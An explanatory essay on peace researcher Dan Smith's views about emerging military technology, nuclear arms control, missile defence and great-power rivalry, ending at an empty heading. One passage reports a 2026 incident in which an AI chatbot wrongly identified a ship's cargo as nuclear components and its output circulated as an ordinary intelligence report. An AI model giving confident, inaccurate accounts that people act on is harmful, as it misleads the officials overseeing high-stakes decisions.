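# Dan Smith on emerging technology, great-power rivalry and weakened multilateralism

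## Dan Smith's work at SIPRI and the record of these views

Dan Smith (born 1951) is a British peace researcher who directed the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) from 2015 to 2025. In the institute's Yearbook, in essays and interviews, and at conferences, he argued that international security was getting worse. He attributed this to new military technology, which makes the arms race harder to measure and speeds up crises, to distrust among the great powers, and to the failure of global institutions at their most important tasks. He recommends selective cooperation and dialogue.

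### Career

Smith came to the subject as a campaigner. After graduating in English literature from Cambridge in 1973, he went straight to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), the British movement against nuclear weapons, and became its general secretary just after his 22nd birthday. In a 2020 interview with Stein Tønnesson, who had succeeded him as director of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Smith recalled that CND's literature mostly appealed to people who already agreed with it. He pushed for pamphlets and briefings that might win over someone with an open mind. He found that research was the part of the job he liked, and left in January 1976 to do it full time. He stayed in the movement as an unpaid officer, chairing European Nuclear Disarmament in 1981–82 and serving as vice-chair of CND from 1984 to 1987.

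According to his Doha Forum speaker biography, Smith directed PRIO from 1993 to 2001 and ran International Alert, a London-based peacebuilding organisation, from 2003 until he moved to SIPRI in 2015. He is now a non-resident senior fellow at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva and a visiting professor at Nagasaki University. He lives in Stockholm, where he works as an independent consultant.

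Smith told Tønnesson that he was still against most of what he had opposed as a student but was less sure how to change it, so he is not a neutral judge of nuclear strategy. He also has no training in the social sciences or engineering. He said that he had sometimes felt the lack of theory and method, but that having no single discipline made it easier to look at a question from several angles. He writes about quantum sensors and artificial intelligence (AI) as a generalist who relies on specialists, several of them his former staff.

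### SIPRI and the vocabulary of arms control

SIPRI dates from 1966. Its statutes task it with scientific research on conflict and cooperation, to understand the conditions for a stable peace. *Reflections on the challenges of systemic disruption* (Haggag 2026), the introduction to the institute's 60th-anniversary Yearbook, describes how its research programme grew. During the cold war the staff concentrated on weapons of mass destruction, the arms trade and arms control. The institute later took up peace operations, climate change and food security, and more recently added programmes on AI and autonomous weapons, quantum technologies, cyber space and outer space.

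The institute's reputation rests on its data. Its researchers use open sources to estimate what states spend on their armed forces, what arms companies produce and which weapons move between countries. Haggag puts world military spending in 2025 at a record $2.89 trillion, up 41 per cent since 2016. Governments across the political spectrum cite figures like these, so SIPRI's director gets a hearing that a campaigner would not.

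Much of Smith's vocabulary dates from the cold war. *Arms control* means agreed limits on weapons or their use, usually with a way to check compliance. Two agreements come up repeatedly. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and ended in 2019. New START, signed in 2010, limited the strategic (roughly, long-range) nuclear forces of the United States and Russia and expired in February 2026.

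*Deterrence* means preventing an attack, either by threatening retaliation or by being able to defeat the attack. Strategists call the latter deterrence by denial, and missile defence is the usual example. *Strategic stability* is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first or to build up its forces. The two are connected because neither side gains by striking first if each can retaliate after any attack. Anything that might find a side's hidden missiles, or shoot them down in flight, weakens that side's confidence that it can retaliate, even if nobody ever uses it.

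An arms race is *qualitative* when states compete over what their weapons and supporting systems can do, and quantitative when they compete over how many they have. *Emerging technology*, in this debate, covers AI, cyber, space, quantum and hypersonic capabilities with military uses. (Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way.)

The political terms are less precise. Smith uses *great powers* to mean China, Russia and the United States. *Multilateralism* means that many states handle shared problems through common institutions, treaties and rules. Smith prefers the term *world order*. *International stability, human security and the nuclear challenge*, his introduction to the 2025 Yearbook, defines it as the institutions, treaties, laws and norms through which international relations are arranged. He added that there are several orders,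 for trade, security, the environment, human rights, health and more. Some are formal and some are not, and states accept them to differing degrees, so he thinks the common Western phrase "the rules-based international order" can mislead.

### Signed writing and interviews

The best evidence of Smith's views is the writing he signed, including the introductions he wrote to the SIPRI Yearbook as director. "International stability and human security in 2017" opened the 2018 edition, and the introductions to the 2023 and 2024 editions changed only the year in that title. The 2018 introduction covered arms control first, including the new treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, and then tensions between the major powers (SIPRI 2018). The 2019 introduction discussed the INF Treaty at some length.

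Smith set out these views most fully in his 2025 Yearbook introduction, which combined the state of arms control, the technological arms race and the crisis of world order in a single argument about nuclear risk. Yearbook chapters normally stop at the end of the year under review, but Smith extended this one into the first quarter of 2025, reasoning that an analysis that ignored the new Trump administration would be incomplete.

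In these introductions, Smith synthesizes the volume's data chapters, think-tank papers and a good deal of journalism, all cited in footnotes, and offers his own judgements where evidence is lacking. A reader can check the warhead counts and spending totals against the rest of the volume, but the claims about where technology is heading need testing against other work.

Smith also produced shorter pieces between Yearbooks. He published his impressions of the 2017 Munich Security Conference on his blog as "European security in its winter of discontent", according to SIPRI's *Annual Review 2017*. He wrote on arms control for *The Security Times* in 2018 and 2019. He also wrote *Munich Security Conference* (2019), an essay on that year's gathering, for the news agency Inter Press Service. SIPRI filmed him for a series of brief commentaries, *Peace Points*. He told Tønnesson that a long scholarly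 report can help as background, but that the decisive influence on policy usually comes from a conversation and a two-page note.

Interviews also give Smith's views in his own words, but someone else picks the subject. In his 2019 interviews he discussed cyber technology and did not mention AI. He told the German peace organisation forumZFD that spring that a society which depends on computer networks is vulnerable through them, and that the threats come from governments, hacker groups and companies spying on their rivals. He argued that no government can deal with all of these alone, however sophisticated its own systems, so security in cyberspace has to come from cooperation.

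Smith was more careful that September, when Lilienström (2019), in *International Cooperation Required to Solve World's Severest Problems*, asked how exposed Germany and its allies were to "hybrid" threats. He answered that every European country already suffered cyber incidents from many sources, but that hybrid warfare normally involves armed force too, and he rated that risk as relatively low for NATO and EU countries at the time. When Lilienström said that China had 2,000 ballistic missiles of the kind the INF Treaty had covered, Smith replied that the total was about 1,700 on the highest estimate, plus at most some 300 cruise missiles, and that it included conventional as well as nuclear warheads. He put China's nuclear warheads at about 300, against more than 6,000 each for the United States and Russia. He said he would welcome a treaty that included China, but doubted that Beijing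 would find the offer credible just after Washington and Moscow had given up the INF Treaty.

In the conversation with Tønnesson, a year later and in the middle of the pandemic, Smith said that a single phone call could extend New START by five years, but that it was not at all clear anyone would make it. Presidents Biden and Putin agreed to the extension within days of Biden's inauguration in January 2021. Smith had been right that the obstacle was political will, not the treaty's complexity. He closed the interview with the slogan "The new realism is cooperation", a theme of much of what he has said since.

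### The Munich roundtables

Conference sessions need more care as evidence of Smith's views. SIPRI regularly holds events at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of ministers, officials, military officers and analysts on European and North Atlantic security. Smith chaired two SIPRI events there on technology, both with Sibylle Bauer, who led the institute's work on armament and disarmament.

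The first, a closed session titled "Emerging Technologies: Time to Reboot Arms Control?", took place in February 2018. It brought together specialists in cybersecurity, data and humanitarian law with representatives of governments, intergovernmental bodies, think tanks and non-governmental organisations. According to SIPRI (2018), experts in traditional arms control tend to look at discrete items, such as tanks, nuclear weapons and missiles. New technology does not divide so neatly into items, so people from several disciplines first have to agree on definitions, then on which forum should deal with the matter, and then on concrete recommendations to governments. SIPRI's account does not go beyond these steps or answer the question in the session's title.

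By February 2020 the subject had narrowed to "Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Stability". According to SIPRI, participants started from the view that AI was already influencing deterrence between nuclear-armed states. They discussed how a weaker nuclear power could build AI into its military platforms to make up for its inferiority in other capabilities, while a stronger one might use AI to reinforce its dominance and behave more provocatively. Either change could unsettle a relationship that both sides had grown used to. But AI and related technologies can also help stability by increasing transparency and reducing the risk of accidental nuclear use. The participants discussed how to manage these opposing effects while keeping nuclear disarmament on the agenda and keeping up with the technology. SIPRI did not report any conclusion about which effect is larger.

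SIPRI also did not attribute any of these points to a named speaker. Smith later made some of them himself. In the 2025 Yearbook he wrote that the new technologies could help to monitor compliance with agreements, and that faster decisions in a crisis raise the danger of war by mistake. His discussion of the arms race there does not include the idea that AI might let weaker nuclear states catch up. Someone in Munich presumably raised it, but it is impossible to tell who. A chair's job is to get others talking, so a SIPRI summary of a closed session is not a statement by Smith, and neither is any other summary without named speakers. Such a summary is good evidence of what the institute under his direction thought worth discussing and of what people in the room raised. Smith's own position is found in his signed texts, his interviews and the remarks that SIPRI quoted or reported under his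 name.

The distinction between Smith's own statements and unsigned SIPRI material matters most where the unsigned material is closest to his argument. SIPRI holds a separate yearly meeting on military questions, the Stockholm Security Conference, and its theme for 2021 was "Battlefields of the Future". In the announcement, which Beirat Zivile Krisenprävention (2021), a German advisory board on crisis prevention, passed on, the organisers wrote that rapid technological development creates a sense of urgency and that growing distrust among great powers reinforces it. This is very close to Smith's thesis, but he did not sign it. His closing remarks, as quoted by SIPRI (2021), were shorter and vaguer. He spoke of "the importance of not racing to technology", of the need for new ideas, and of thinking about how security connects with issues outside its own domain.

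### The Stockholm Forum

The Stockholm Forum on Peace and Development is SIPRI's largest public event. It began in 2014 as a joint venture with the Swedish foreign ministry, and Smith told Tønnesson that attending that spring helped draw him to the institute. The Forum record contains little on military technology. SIPRI's *2021 Stockholm Forum opens, multilateral solutions the key to promoting peace* (2021) contains no remark by Smith. More than 4,300 people had registered an interest in that year's online programme, which was about "compound risk". In 2022, Smith said that the environmental and security crises intersect locally and globally, and that policymakers should look for the connections (SIPRI, 2022).

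In 2023 and 2024, Smith spoke about cooperation. At the end of the 2023 meeting he said that layered problems require layered solutions and that successful societies are the ones that cooperate, according to SIPRI's *2023 Stockholm Forum concludes, emphasizes need for inclusive respectful collaboration* (2023). The opening panel in 2024 was about trust. Smith picked out climate diplomacy as a way to rebuild it, and spoke of a balance between what is possible now and the structural imbalances that will have to wait, according to SIPRI's *2024 Stockholm Forum opens, focuses on a divided world* (2024). The institute's account of the 2025 opening does not mention him.

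The Forum's subject partly explains this silence. Its participants come largely from development, humanitarian and peacebuilding work, and SIPRI discussed weapons technology at other events. The Stockholm Security Conference held a plenary on emerging technologies and a session on AI and robotics in 2018, and its whole 2019 programme was on "Conflict and Technology". The written summaries of the Forum also give each speaker only a sentence or two. Anyone who wants more of what Smith said there will have to watch the videos. SIPRI's *2022 Stockholm Forum* (2022) announced recordings of 35 sessions from that year alone on the institute's YouTube channel.

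## How new technology changes the nuclear arms race

Smith covers military technology in less than three pages of the 2025 Yearbook introduction, under the heading "A new nuclear arms race?", and makes two independent claims. He expects a more qualitative race, in which nobody will know who is ahead and treaties that mainly count weapons will no longer be enough. He also thinks artificial intelligence, because it handles data so quickly, will speed up decisions in a crisis and make war by mistake more likely.

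### Why counting may no longer be enough

New START worked largely by capping the numbers of deployed warheads, missiles and bombers, and each side could use the totals to judge roughly where it stood. Smith expects much of the coming competition to take place in cyberspace, outer space and ocean space, where totals are less informative. Better software for identifying a submarine's signature, or a satellite that tracks missiles more accurately, can shift the balance without changing any total, and the other side may not find out until a crisis. Participants in SIPRI's 2018 Munich roundtable had encountered the same problem with technology that can't be counted as separate items.

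Smith words his claims more cautiously in the chapter than in the publicity for it. In the chapter, he wrote that the race "may be more qualitative rather than quantitative", but he left out the "may" in the short summary on SIPRI's website. SIPRI's press release, *Nuclear risks grow as new arms race looms* (2025), quotes him as saying that the new race "carries much more risk and uncertainty than the last one", whereas in the chapter he calls the risks "more diverse and more serious". In *Risk of nuclear war grows amid new arms race* (2025), a report by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), he said that the race would be as much about AI, cyberspace and outer space as about missiles and bombs, and as much about software as hardware. Those words are in neither the chapter's section on the arms race nor the press release, and probably come from the interview he gave DW for the article.

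The cold war arms race was also qualitative. Both sides built more accurate missiles, put several warheads on each and made their submarines quieter. Their treaties also limited more than numbers. The INF Treaty abolished a whole class of missile, defined by range, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned certain kinds of missile defence outright, including any based in space. Smith calls the old arms control formulas "largely numerical", which allows for these exceptions. But the exceptions do make the problem narrower, because they show that negotiators have managed to restrict what weapons can do when inspectors or satellites could see them. Negotiators have no comparable experience with software.

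Smith expects AI and quantum tools to help monitor compliance with arms control treaties. This is plausible for silos, submarines and bombers, which treaties already had ways to count, because software can search far more satellite images than analysts can. It is much less plausible for the code inside a warning system, which a government can copy, alter or hide.

The number of warheads still matters. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the world total fell slightly in the year to January 2026, from 12,241 to 12,187, because states were still dismantling retired warheads. But the number in military stockpiles, available for use, rose from 9,614 to 9,745, and the number deployed on missiles and aircraft rose from 3,912 to 4,012. In March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal and said that France would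 stop publishing its size. Britain had already stopped publishing the size of its own. So part of the growing uncertainty about the size of arsenals comes from ordinary secrecy rather than new technology. Smith's claim that numerical limits would not suffice still allows for them to be useful.

Smith also treats the three domains unevenly. His submarine example covers ocean space in some detail. On cyberspace, he says mainly that quantum technologies will probably have a large effect on cryptography standards, and therefore on the security of communications. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that computer networks have relied on. He does not explain how that would alter a nuclear balance, and his 2019 interviews dealt more with the exposure of whole societies to cyberattack than with nuclear forces. He mentions outer space but gives no worked example. The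 section omits hypersonic weapons, which most lists of emerging military technology include. The omission is surprising because manoeuvring at high speed is one of the obvious ways to get past a missile defence, and France is developing a hypersonic nuclear cruise missile.

### Quantum sensing and submarines

Nuclear-powered submarines are the part of a nuclear force that an enemy is least likely to destroy, because they can hide in the ocean. A state that loses its silos and airfields can still retaliate from the sea. Quantum sensors measure tiny changes in magnetic fields or gravity by their effect on atoms. Smith argues that if these sensors made submarines easier to find, they could become a new source of instability, but he says it is too early to be sure of the full impact. He cites a *Popular Mechanics* article for the submarine claim.

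The physics gives some reason for doubt. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with roughly the cube of the distance, so a sensor a thousand times more sensitive would detect the same hull only about ten times further away. If a present-day instrument works at a few hundred metres, its successor would work at a few kilometres, in an ocean thousands of kilometres across. The actual range would be shorter, because a more sensitive instrument also picks up more magnetic noise from waves, seabed rocks and solar storms.

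An attacker would also have to find every submarine on patrol and track them all until the attack. Missing one would leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. The need to find them all protects the United States, which has several submarines at sea, better than it protects Britain, whose continuous patrol can depend on a single one. Britain is building four new missile submarines to maintain that patrol.

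There is still reason to worry despite both points. Large numbers of cheap sensors on drones or the seabed could make up for their short range, particularly if AI can detect a faint pattern in their combined data. A government that suspects its submarines are exposed may also build more weapons or put its other forces on higher alert, regardless of what the sensors can do. But the evidence that the oceans will become transparent is thin, and it supports little more than Smith's conditional wording.

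### Missile defence

Smith traces the American case for missile defence through three stages. President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, hoping that the ability to destroy Soviet missiles in flight would let the United States stop relying on the threat of retaliation. The technology fell far short. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration justified missile defence mainly as protection against small attacks by states such as Iran and North Korea, and continued to deter Russia and China by threatening retaliation. In January 2025 Trump returned to Reagan's aim and ordered a shield against "any foreign aerial attack on the Homeland". The project was first called the Iron Dome, after Israel's defence against short-range missiles, and was later renamed the Golden Dome.

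Smith argues that a shield against nuclear attack has offensive as well as defensive value. In strategic theory, a state with an effective shield can use its own nuclear weapons without fearing retaliation, so deterrence no longer restrains it. Its rivals will foresee this and invest in ways to get past the shield.

Smith notes that nobody has tested these missile defences against a real long-range attack, and he advises caution about the more ambitious claims for them. The usual technical objection is that a shield would have to be nearly perfect to matter. If a state fired 1,000 warheads and the defence stopped 90% of them, 100 would still arrive. That would be a catastrophe, so the defender would still be deterred.

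The result changes if the defender strikes first. If its first strike destroys 900 of the rival's 1,000 warheads on the ground, only 100 are left for retaliation. The shield stops 90 of those, and ten get through. Ten nuclear explosions would still be a disaster on a scale no country has known, but the rival's planners may fear that the defender would accept it in a crisis. A country with a smaller arsenal has even more reason to worry. At the same rates, the first strike would leave China with about 62 of its roughly 620 warheads, and about six of those would get past the shield. A mediocre defence can therefore unsettle a rival even though it could never stop a full attack.

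Events since Smith wrote support the prediction about rivals. SIPRI reports that in 2025 North Korea tested highly manoeuvrable missiles designed to evade defences. Russia claimed a successful flight of more than 14,000 kilometres for the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that Putin has promoted since 2018 as a way past American defences. The estimated cost of the Golden Dome has reached $1.2 trillion. But the simplest way to overcome missile defences is to send more warheads than they can stop, so here the qualitative race feeds the quantitative one. A limit on warheads would therefore achieve more if it came with a limit on defences.

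### Faster decisions and the Petrov case

Smith does not think any of this technology makes a deliberate nuclear war sensible. He writes that starting one would be self-destruction, even for a country losing a conventional war, and even if it had better missile defence, could find submarines more easily and believed itself ahead in every technology. His main concern is therefore inadvertent war, in which a technical fault combines with human error at a time of hostility and suspicion. His view of deliberate war is in tension with the argument about the shield. If launching is always irrational, the shield does not really free anyone to launch, so the two claims are consistent only if leaders might wrongly believe that it does.

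His example is from September 1983. A few weeks earlier, Soviet air defence had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into restricted airspace, and relations with Washington were very tense. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre of the Soviet early-warning system when the system reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more. If Petrov had believed it, he would have passed the warning to his superiors.

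Petrov doubted the warning because he did not fully trust the software and because an attack with only five missiles seemed illogical, since it would have left the Soviet Union with most of its forces and strong reason to use them. DW recounts that he waited instead of relaying the warning immediately. It was a false alarm. Smith claims only that Petrov's superiors, wrongly thinking they were under attack, might otherwise have decided to retaliate. He then asks whether future Petrovs and their superiors will have the time and opportunity to decide, and whether the emphasis on speed will leave them any place in the process.

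The 1983 case can support arguments both for and against using AI in early warning. The machine that failed was not AI in the modern sense, and better software might have recognised the false signal. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, however fast the computer is, so if software sorts the data in one minute instead of five, the people in charge gain four minutes to think.

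Officials could use those minutes to deliberate, or armed forces could use them to act sooner. SIPRI (2025), in a paper on AI and nuclear risk, noted that military AI could cut the time needed to detect a threat and coordinate a response, even when it has no connection to nuclear weapons. The paper saw a danger that such systems would also push officials to react faster. Armed forces do seem to want to act faster. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into conventional forces and nuclear command systems, and the Pentagon describes the goal as a "decision advantage". That advantage comes from acting before the other side does, which uses up the time saved. Smith's second claim therefore depends more on his view of great-power relations than on the software.

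Another part of the debate is about whether a government would let a machine decide to launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives several reasons to think that none will soon. AI systems have proved very hard to make robust against deliberate deception, there are no data from past nuclear wars to train them on, American law and a 2024 understanding with China favour human control, and the use of nuclear weapons will always be a political decision. These are good reasons, but they don't weaken Smith's argument, because the accident he describes happens with people still in charge. He told DW that there has to be a red line against AI deciding on nuclear launch, and that political and military leaders would probably all agree.

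NDTV's *AI For Nuclear Launch Decision Is "True Doomsday Scenario"* (2025) and Mukherjee's *AI and Nuclear Weapons?* (2025), written for the Indian outlet NewsX, both quoted Smith as warning of "true doomsday scenarios" if AI ever took over the launch decision entirely. Both attributed the quotation to the Yearbook introduction, but it is not in the section on the arms race, where Smith discusses AI, or in SIPRI's press release. Its origin is unknown. The two outlets ran it on the same day with much the same surrounding text, so they may have taken it from a common source such as a news agency. The quotation fits what Smith told DW about a red line, but it is not evidence for what the chapter says about speed.

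### When people rely on what AI tells them

A future Petrov also needs grounds to doubt the system. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says that the people operating a system based on neural networks may lack the time or information to challenge its mistake. An incident in the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, shows how that information can go missing.

CNN first reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) that an AI error nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) sets out the sequence of events. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about the ship, using intelligence related to its manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts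 and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

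One of CNN's four sources said that the episode "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, went further and wrote that it could have led to human extinction. Boarding a ship would have had to escalate a long way to cause that. China might have protested or retaliated in some limited way, and the sources are anonymous. But the case is close to what Smith feared, with a technical error and a hurried response between two nuclear powers. An important difference from 1983 is that Petrov saw a raw warning that looked wrong, whereas the American officers saw a report in the usual format, which apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence work. The report's presentation did at least as much harm as the speed of events. Somebody still checked in time, which counts in favour of keeping people in the process. According to Schuler, however, the US military and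 intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

Slovic and Lin (2026), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that AI could bring about a nuclear war without launching anything or even recommending a strike. It can overwhelm leaders with warnings and interpretations, some of them false, when those leaders already find it hard to grasp what nuclear war would mean. The European Leadership Network (2026), a think tank that held a workshop on bias in nuclear decisions, likewise concluded that decision-support systems promise speed and precision but introduce new biases.

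Slovic and Lin go beyond Smith in arguing that accurate information would not solve the problem. Their evidence comes from survey experiments with nearly 3,000 American adults, published as *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a major city would end sooner, with no more American troops killed. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent among those told it would kill 100,000 civilians, and only slightly lower, at 27.6 per cent, among those told it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin call this psychic numbing, meaning that past a certain scale people stop feeling the difference between larger and smaller death tolls.

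The participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger strike, which would kill 2 million people, fell to 5.1 per cent, but 40 per cent now chose one of the two nuclear strikes, mostly the smaller, which looked moderate by comparison. The Arms Control Association warns that commanders under pressure may receive AI-generated lists of options. The experiment suggests that adding an extreme option to such a list could make a less extreme but still terrible one more attractive, even when every figure in the list is correct.

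The experiment asked members of the public a hypothetical question, so it tested neither AI nor real leaders. Respondents carried no responsibility for the result, and they had already answered once before they saw the options together. The findings still expose a gap in Smith's reassurance that starting a nuclear war is never rational. He reasons that it would be self-destruction, which holds when the enemy can retaliate with nuclear weapons. In the survey, Iran had no nuclear weapons, and about three in ten respondents were willing to use them against it.

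## Distrust between the great powers and the weakening of institutions

Smith fears that governments that expect the worst of one another could make a hurried mistake. In October 2018, after President Trump told a political rally that he would withdraw from the INF Treaty, Smith described how the United States and Russia had come to expect the worst of each other. He wrote in an essay published by SIPRI that month that the whole structure of US–Russian nuclear arms control had been crumbling for years and that Trump's announcement only confirmed it.

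### The end of the INF Treaty

The structure rested on the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. As the cold war ended, governments added four more agreements, including the INF Treaty. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) set equal caps on the heavy weapons of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. START I cut long-range nuclear forces. In 1991 Washington and Moscow also made parallel pledges, without a treaty, to eliminate thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. The world's stock of warheads fell by almost 80 per cent, from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 14,700 at the start of 2018, with the fastest decline in the 1990s, when relations were at their best.

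The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. Russia effectively left the CFE Treaty in 2015, arguing that equal caps were no longer fair once five former Warsaw Pact members had joined NATO. By then each side was also accusing the other of cheating on the INF Treaty. The United States had said publicly since July 2014 that Russia had developed a ground-launched cruise missile with a range of more than 500 kilometres, apparently by putting a modified naval missile on a mobile land launcher. Russia denied this and said that the Americans used banned missiles for target practice, that some of their drones were in effect cruise missiles, and that the launch tubes of their missile defence system in Europe could fire intermediate-range missiles. The United States rejected all three charges.

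The treaty had a body for such disputes, the Special Verification Commission, but it did not meet between 2003 and November 2016. American suspicions arose during those years, and Russia complained that Washington had gone public instead of using the commission. Regular meetings might not have saved the treaty. Smith (2019), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of that year's Yearbook, noted that the commission discussed the missile in November 2016 and December 2017 but made no progress. He found it hard to say how much Russia's complaint about procedure mattered.

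Pavel Baev, a researcher at PRIO, Smith's former institute, published a reply within days of the essay. He called the essay informative and thoughtful but explained the treaty's end differently. Baev (2018) argued in *The INF Treaty Demise* that Moscow had long wanted to scrap the treaty but did not want the blame, so it provoked the Trump administration into leaving first. Washington had its own reasons to go, because the treaty did not limit China's build-up and the parties could not adapt it to new weapons. Baev still thought Moscow had miscalculated, since the treaty confirmed Russia's standing as America's nuclear equal.

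Baev also considered the American charge solid, whereas Smith had set out both sides' accusations without choosing between them. Baev's view gained support in December 2018, when NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the American finding, partly because French and Dutch intelligence claimed to have confirmed it independently. Baev's account also explains why the commission failed, because two governments that both want to leave a treaty have little reason to settle a dispute about it. Inspectors might have settled the question about launch tubes, but they could not have changed either government's wish to leave. At a SIPRI lunch in Munich the following February, participants stressed the need to separate the treaty's political problems from its technical ones, according to SIPRI (2019).

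### The Munich commentaries

Across Smith's reports from the Munich Security Conference, his concern spreads from relations with Russia to the West itself, and then to the whole world order. In February 2016, in a blog post republished as openDemocracy's *European security. Crisis?*, he described mutual mistrust "bordering on open hostility" and a damaged and strained international system for managing risk. But he also asked whether this was really a crisis. He noted that Russia and the West still cooperated over Iran's nuclear programme and on carrying out New START, and that perhaps Western confidence and Russian passivity after the cold war were never going to last.

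A year later, with Trump in office, Smith was less relaxed. In his chapter for the 2017 Yearbook, *Introduction. International security, armament and disarmament*, he judged that the balance seemed to be tipping towards the negative. Before that year's Munich conference, he told von Hein (2017), in the DW interview *SIPRI chief*, that big powers always want a system that favours them. In the past, even during the cold war, they had also been invested in the system itself, and he wanted to know whether they still were. After the conference, he wrote in a post on SIPRI's website (SIPRI, 2017) that the meeting had been less about the security of the West than about the West itself. Vice-President Pence had promised NATO unwavering support but offered no specifics. Smith also noted that the Russian and Iranian foreign ministers taunted the West about its decline, while Chinese speakers defended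 parts of globalisation. He expected that difference between Moscow and Beijing to matter for the next decade.

In 2019 everyone in Munich was talking about the INF Treaty, which had interested only specialists the year before. Smith wondered whether the most likely result was an asymmetric competition, in which each side reacts to the other's new weapons without trying to match them. He saw little appetite for a rethink and thought most participants wanted America to restore the old order. In his 2019 Yearbook chapter, he wrote that no great power strongly supported the status quo and that the appetite for cooperation was shrinking as the need for it grew. He still saw hope in "the improving health of the UN".

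### Rising, declining and disaffected powers

By 2025 that hope had faded. In that year's Yearbook, Smith described China as a rising power, Russia as a declining one and the United States under Trump as "a profoundly disaffected power". All three want to be free of agreed rules when they are inconvenient, so none is committed to upholding the world order. In 2019 he had found the American position the strangest of the three, because the United States had done so much to shape the institutions it now resented and had long benefited from them.

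The American disaffection in this diagnosis depends on who is president. Smith called the situation in 2025 a repeat of Trump's first term, which implies that the disaffection lapsed under Biden. But arms control kept declining while Biden was president. Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, though he promised to respect its limits, and Russia and the United States did not negotiate a successor. Smith dates the wider decline back at least two decades. American disaffection has made it worse but cannot be the main cause.

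Smith also blames the order's supposed defenders, arguing that their double standards, above all on war crimes and violations of sovereignty, have emboldened governments that object to the rules. His 2019 chapter gives an example from April 2018, when the United States, Britain and France responded to a suspected chemical attack in a suburb of Damascus by firing 105 missiles at Syrian targets before international inspectors could investigate. Smith accepted that punishing and deterring the use of chemical weapons might be legitimate aims, but objected that the strikes breached Syria's sovereignty and so weakened respect for international law. It is harder to show that such cases embolden anyone, because governments that break the rules often point to Western hypocrisy but might have broken them anyway.

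Smith argues that global institutions cannot currently achieve disarmament, manage conflict or handle the ecological crisis. Syria is again an example of how rivalry among the great powers can disable an institution. In 2015 the UN Security Council voted unanimously to create a team to identify who was using chemical weapons there. The team held the Syrian government responsible for four attacks and non-state groups for two. Russia then vetoed an extension of the team's mandate, which ran out in November 2017. Other failures have less to do with the great powers. For example, governments missed their 2024 deadline for a treaty on plastic pollution, and Smith puts much of the blame on consensus rules.

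Smith also acknowledges some success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In the early 1970s, when six states had them, SIPRI counted about 15 others as "near nuclear". Half a century later, only three more states have them: India, Pakistan and North Korea.

### Bargaining among three powers

Trump has wanted China in any new nuclear treaty since his first term. Smith sees some merit in this while China's arsenal is growing, but he warns that a balance among three powers is far harder to design than a balance between two. He gives no figures, but the New START cap of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads can illustrate the problem. If each power could deploy that many, the United States would face 3,100, because it regards both Russia and China as adversaries. If it were allowed 3,100 to match them both, Russia and China would each face a rival with twice their own limit. They would be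 unlikely to accept that, and would probably refuse to be counted as one side. If none of the three accepts any disadvantage, the only limit that would satisfy them all is zero.

Smith's claim is milder, because he expects each power to refuse only to be *seriously* outweighed. Suppose each accepts an opposing total of up to k times its own. Let the American limit be A and the Russian and Chinese limits B each. Washington then needs 2B to be no more than kA, and the other two need A to be no more than kB. Both conditions can hold only if k² is at least 2, so every party must accept an opposing total about 41 per cent larger than its own. At that minimum, an American limit of 1,550 would give Russia and China 1,096 each.

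Under such a deal, Russia would lose its formal equality with the United States, and China would be allowed far more than its present total of roughly 620 warheads. Setting the Russian and Chinese limits at 620 would instead lower the American limit to about 877. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) links China's resistance to a three-way treaty to its smaller arsenal. With arsenals this unequal, a common limit at the American level would barely constrain China for years, and Washington would not consider lowering its own limit to China's level.

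Smith writes that the obvious precedent is the naval treaty of 1922, in which great powers accepted unequal limits on the total tonnage of their large warships: about 500,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 300,000 for Japan and 200,000 each for France and Italy. He thinks the parallel is weak because those five had just won a war as allies. Today China and the United States are plainly adversaries, Russia and the United States alternate between hostility and cooperation, and China and Russia mostly cooperate but have different aims.

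The history of the Washington Naval Conference strengthens Smith's point. The conference also ended Britain's alliance with Japan, so American planners no longer had to worry about a combined British and Japanese tonnage of 800,000 against their own 500,000. Even so, Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the naval treaty. Nobody today has a comparable way to separate China from Russia.

Other nuclear-armed states complicate the calculations further. Russia might want to count British and French warheads with the American ones, and China might want India included, which would mean including Pakistan too.

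### Technology, distrust and interests

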